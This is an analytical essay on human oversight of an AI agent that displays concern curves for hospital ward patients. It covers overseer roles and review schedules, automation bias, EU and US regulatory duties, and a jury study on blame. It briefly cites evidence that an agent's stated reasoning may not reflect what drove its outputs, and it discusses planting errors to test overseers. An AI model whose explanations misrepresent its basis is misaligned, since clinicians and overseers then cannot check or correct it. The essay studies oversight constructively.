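| Behavioural monitoring | The hospital tracks whether reviews get shorter or disagreement gets rarer |
| Training and exercises | Nurses regularly assess patients from the chart alone |
| Workload and scheduling | Nobody watches the display for a whole night shift |
| Role design | The person who audits the agent gains nothing from its success |

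Having clinicians record their own worry before they see the agent's output looks the most useful, because it reduces anchoring and preserves an independent judgement that the hospital can later compare with outcomes. Romero-Brufau and colleagues collected such ratings from nurses, so it is feasible at least in research. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so staff may not welcome it.

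Other remedies are poorly suited to a ward. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, but that would mean showing a false curve for a real patient, so a hospital could do it safely only in a simulation. They also acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Nurses who know that the hospital times their reviews may leave the screen open for longer.

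### Who watches, how often and with what power

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring a system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to intervene, and intervening. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a log showing that staff opened the display would be weak evidence that oversight worked.

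Applying these steps to a ward shows that "overseeing a concern display" can mean monitoring the patient or overseeing the agent. The display helps a nurse monitor the patient, but the agent's level of concern can't show her whether the agent itself is working. A flat curve could mean that the patient is stable or that blood pressure readings stopped arriving at 18:00. To tell the difference, she would need to see which readings the agent lacked.

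Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight of the system over longer periods, often days or weeks, and from enforcement of rules and contracts. They provide a template that asks who does each job, how often, and with what authority. An invented ward might fill it in like this:

| Overseer | How often | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | At each set of observations | Examine the patient, call for help or disregard the curve |
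| Clinical safety officer | Monthly | Compare curves with outcomes and have the agent corrected |
| Compliance officer | At audits and after incidents | Require changes or suspend the agent |

The nurse can overrule the agent about one patient, but she is unlikely to discover that it has been wrong about thirty patients with chronic lung disease. That pattern appears only in pooled data, so her power to overrule the agent does not replace the monthly check.

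The clinician also needs time to review the agent's concerns. If she needs one minute to read a curve and the reasons for it, reviewing 24 patients six times a day takes 2.4 hours. Unless the hospital staffs those hours, she won't have time to exercise her right to question the agent.

People who share responsibility for oversight may also each leave it to the others. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied the template to hiring, where two people were designated as overseers. On a ward, the nurse, the charge nurse and the doctor might all see the same rising curve and assume that somebody else had acted. The template helped reveal such gaps in four fields, including medical diagnostics, but nobody has shown that completing it prevents harm.

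### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

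These duties do not apply yet because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's alert, lists medical devices among these products. A ward display would therefore probably fall under the 2028 date, while systems for triaging emergency patients are on the 2027 list.

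European device law covers software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a display is covered even if it recommends nothing. It is less clear what would count as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes the difficulty of setting standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer recognises automation bias. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards meant to support the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management. A hospital could prove that its nurses had attended a course on automation bias without showing that they could resist it.

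### What the US rules require

In the United States, federal law does not count decision-support software for health professionals as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or patterns of physiological signals. It must work with medical information about patients or medicine in general, and it must support a professional's decisions about care. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

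The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version did not exempt software that gave a risk score for a specific disease. The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single output, including some risk scores, when only one answer makes clinical sense. Time-critical use still counts against an exemption, because a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the software's reasoning.

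A concern signal would be hard to fit within the exemption. Continuous readings from a chest patch form a pattern of physiological signals, so software that analyses them would probably be a device even if it displays the result unobtrusively. A signal built from four-hourly chart entries is more likely to qualify, but the FDA could regard it as time-critical because it is meant to warn of deterioration within hours.

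Independent review also requires reasons that a clinician can check. The ward agent's formula provides them, since a nurse can add up the abnormalities and see why the pressure is 0.52. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, so a clinician could review a language model's fluent explanation and still not know the basis for its output.

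### Blame for waiting

An agent that carries its concern forward also leaves a record of it. Suppose the woman recovering from a bowel operation dies of sepsis, and the agent's stored curve shows concern rising from 16:00. NEWS2 alone would show that her nurse called for help as soon as the total reached 5, but with the curve on record, the nurse would have to explain why the call came six hours after the agent's concern began to rise.

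Such a curve is persuasive in hindsight because a court sees it beside a known outcome, without seeing the patients who had the same curve and went home. In the earlier example of a ward with graded warnings, 78 of the 84 shifts with an amber warning were uneventful.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how an AI finding affects blame. They asked American adults to act as jurors in a written case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The cases differed only in what participants read about an AI system. These are the approximate results for the brain bleed:

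| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 49% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for disagreeing with the AI, but agreeing with it gave no clear protection, since the gap between 50% and 56% could be due to chance. The AI's flag also increased blame in the lung cancer case, although telling participants the false-alarm rate did less to reduce it there. When the AI had also missed the problem, participants were more lenient towards the radiologist if they learned that the AI rarely missed such problems.

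The participants read a short description and answered alone, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or a discussion with other jurors. They also judged a case involving a flag on a single scan, and a curve showing slowly rising concern might seem less damning. The experiment measured blame and did not test whether radiologists change their decisions to avoid it.

Fear of blame could still change them. By the rule used earlier, a nurse who counts a missed deterioration as 30 times as bad as a needless check should act when a patient's risk exceeds about 3.2%. If she counts a miss as 60 times as bad once the agent has recorded its concern, because she might have to defend it in court, her threshold falls to 1.6%. The average risk on that ward was 2%, so although the decision is still hers, the stored curve would give her a reason to call a doctor even for a patient of average risk.

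Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, discuss a related danger called the "moral crumple zone", in which the people around an opaque system take the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. They also cite Ben Green's argument that people can't perform the oversight that policies require of them and that institutions should carry more of the responsibility. On a ward, the hospital decides whether nurses have time to look at the curves and how often anyone checks the agent for errors, but the record of a missed deterioration would still show the nurse's name.

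A hospital could make the record fairer by storing, next to each curve, how often similar curves came before a deterioration. The brain bleed case suggests this could reduce undue blame. The hospital could also log whether anyone had opened the display, since a curve that nobody saw is poor evidence against the nurse. Storing the nurse's own rating of worry is riskier for her. If she enters 4 out of 5 at 20:00 and waits, the rating becomes evidence against her, so she may learn to understate her worry.
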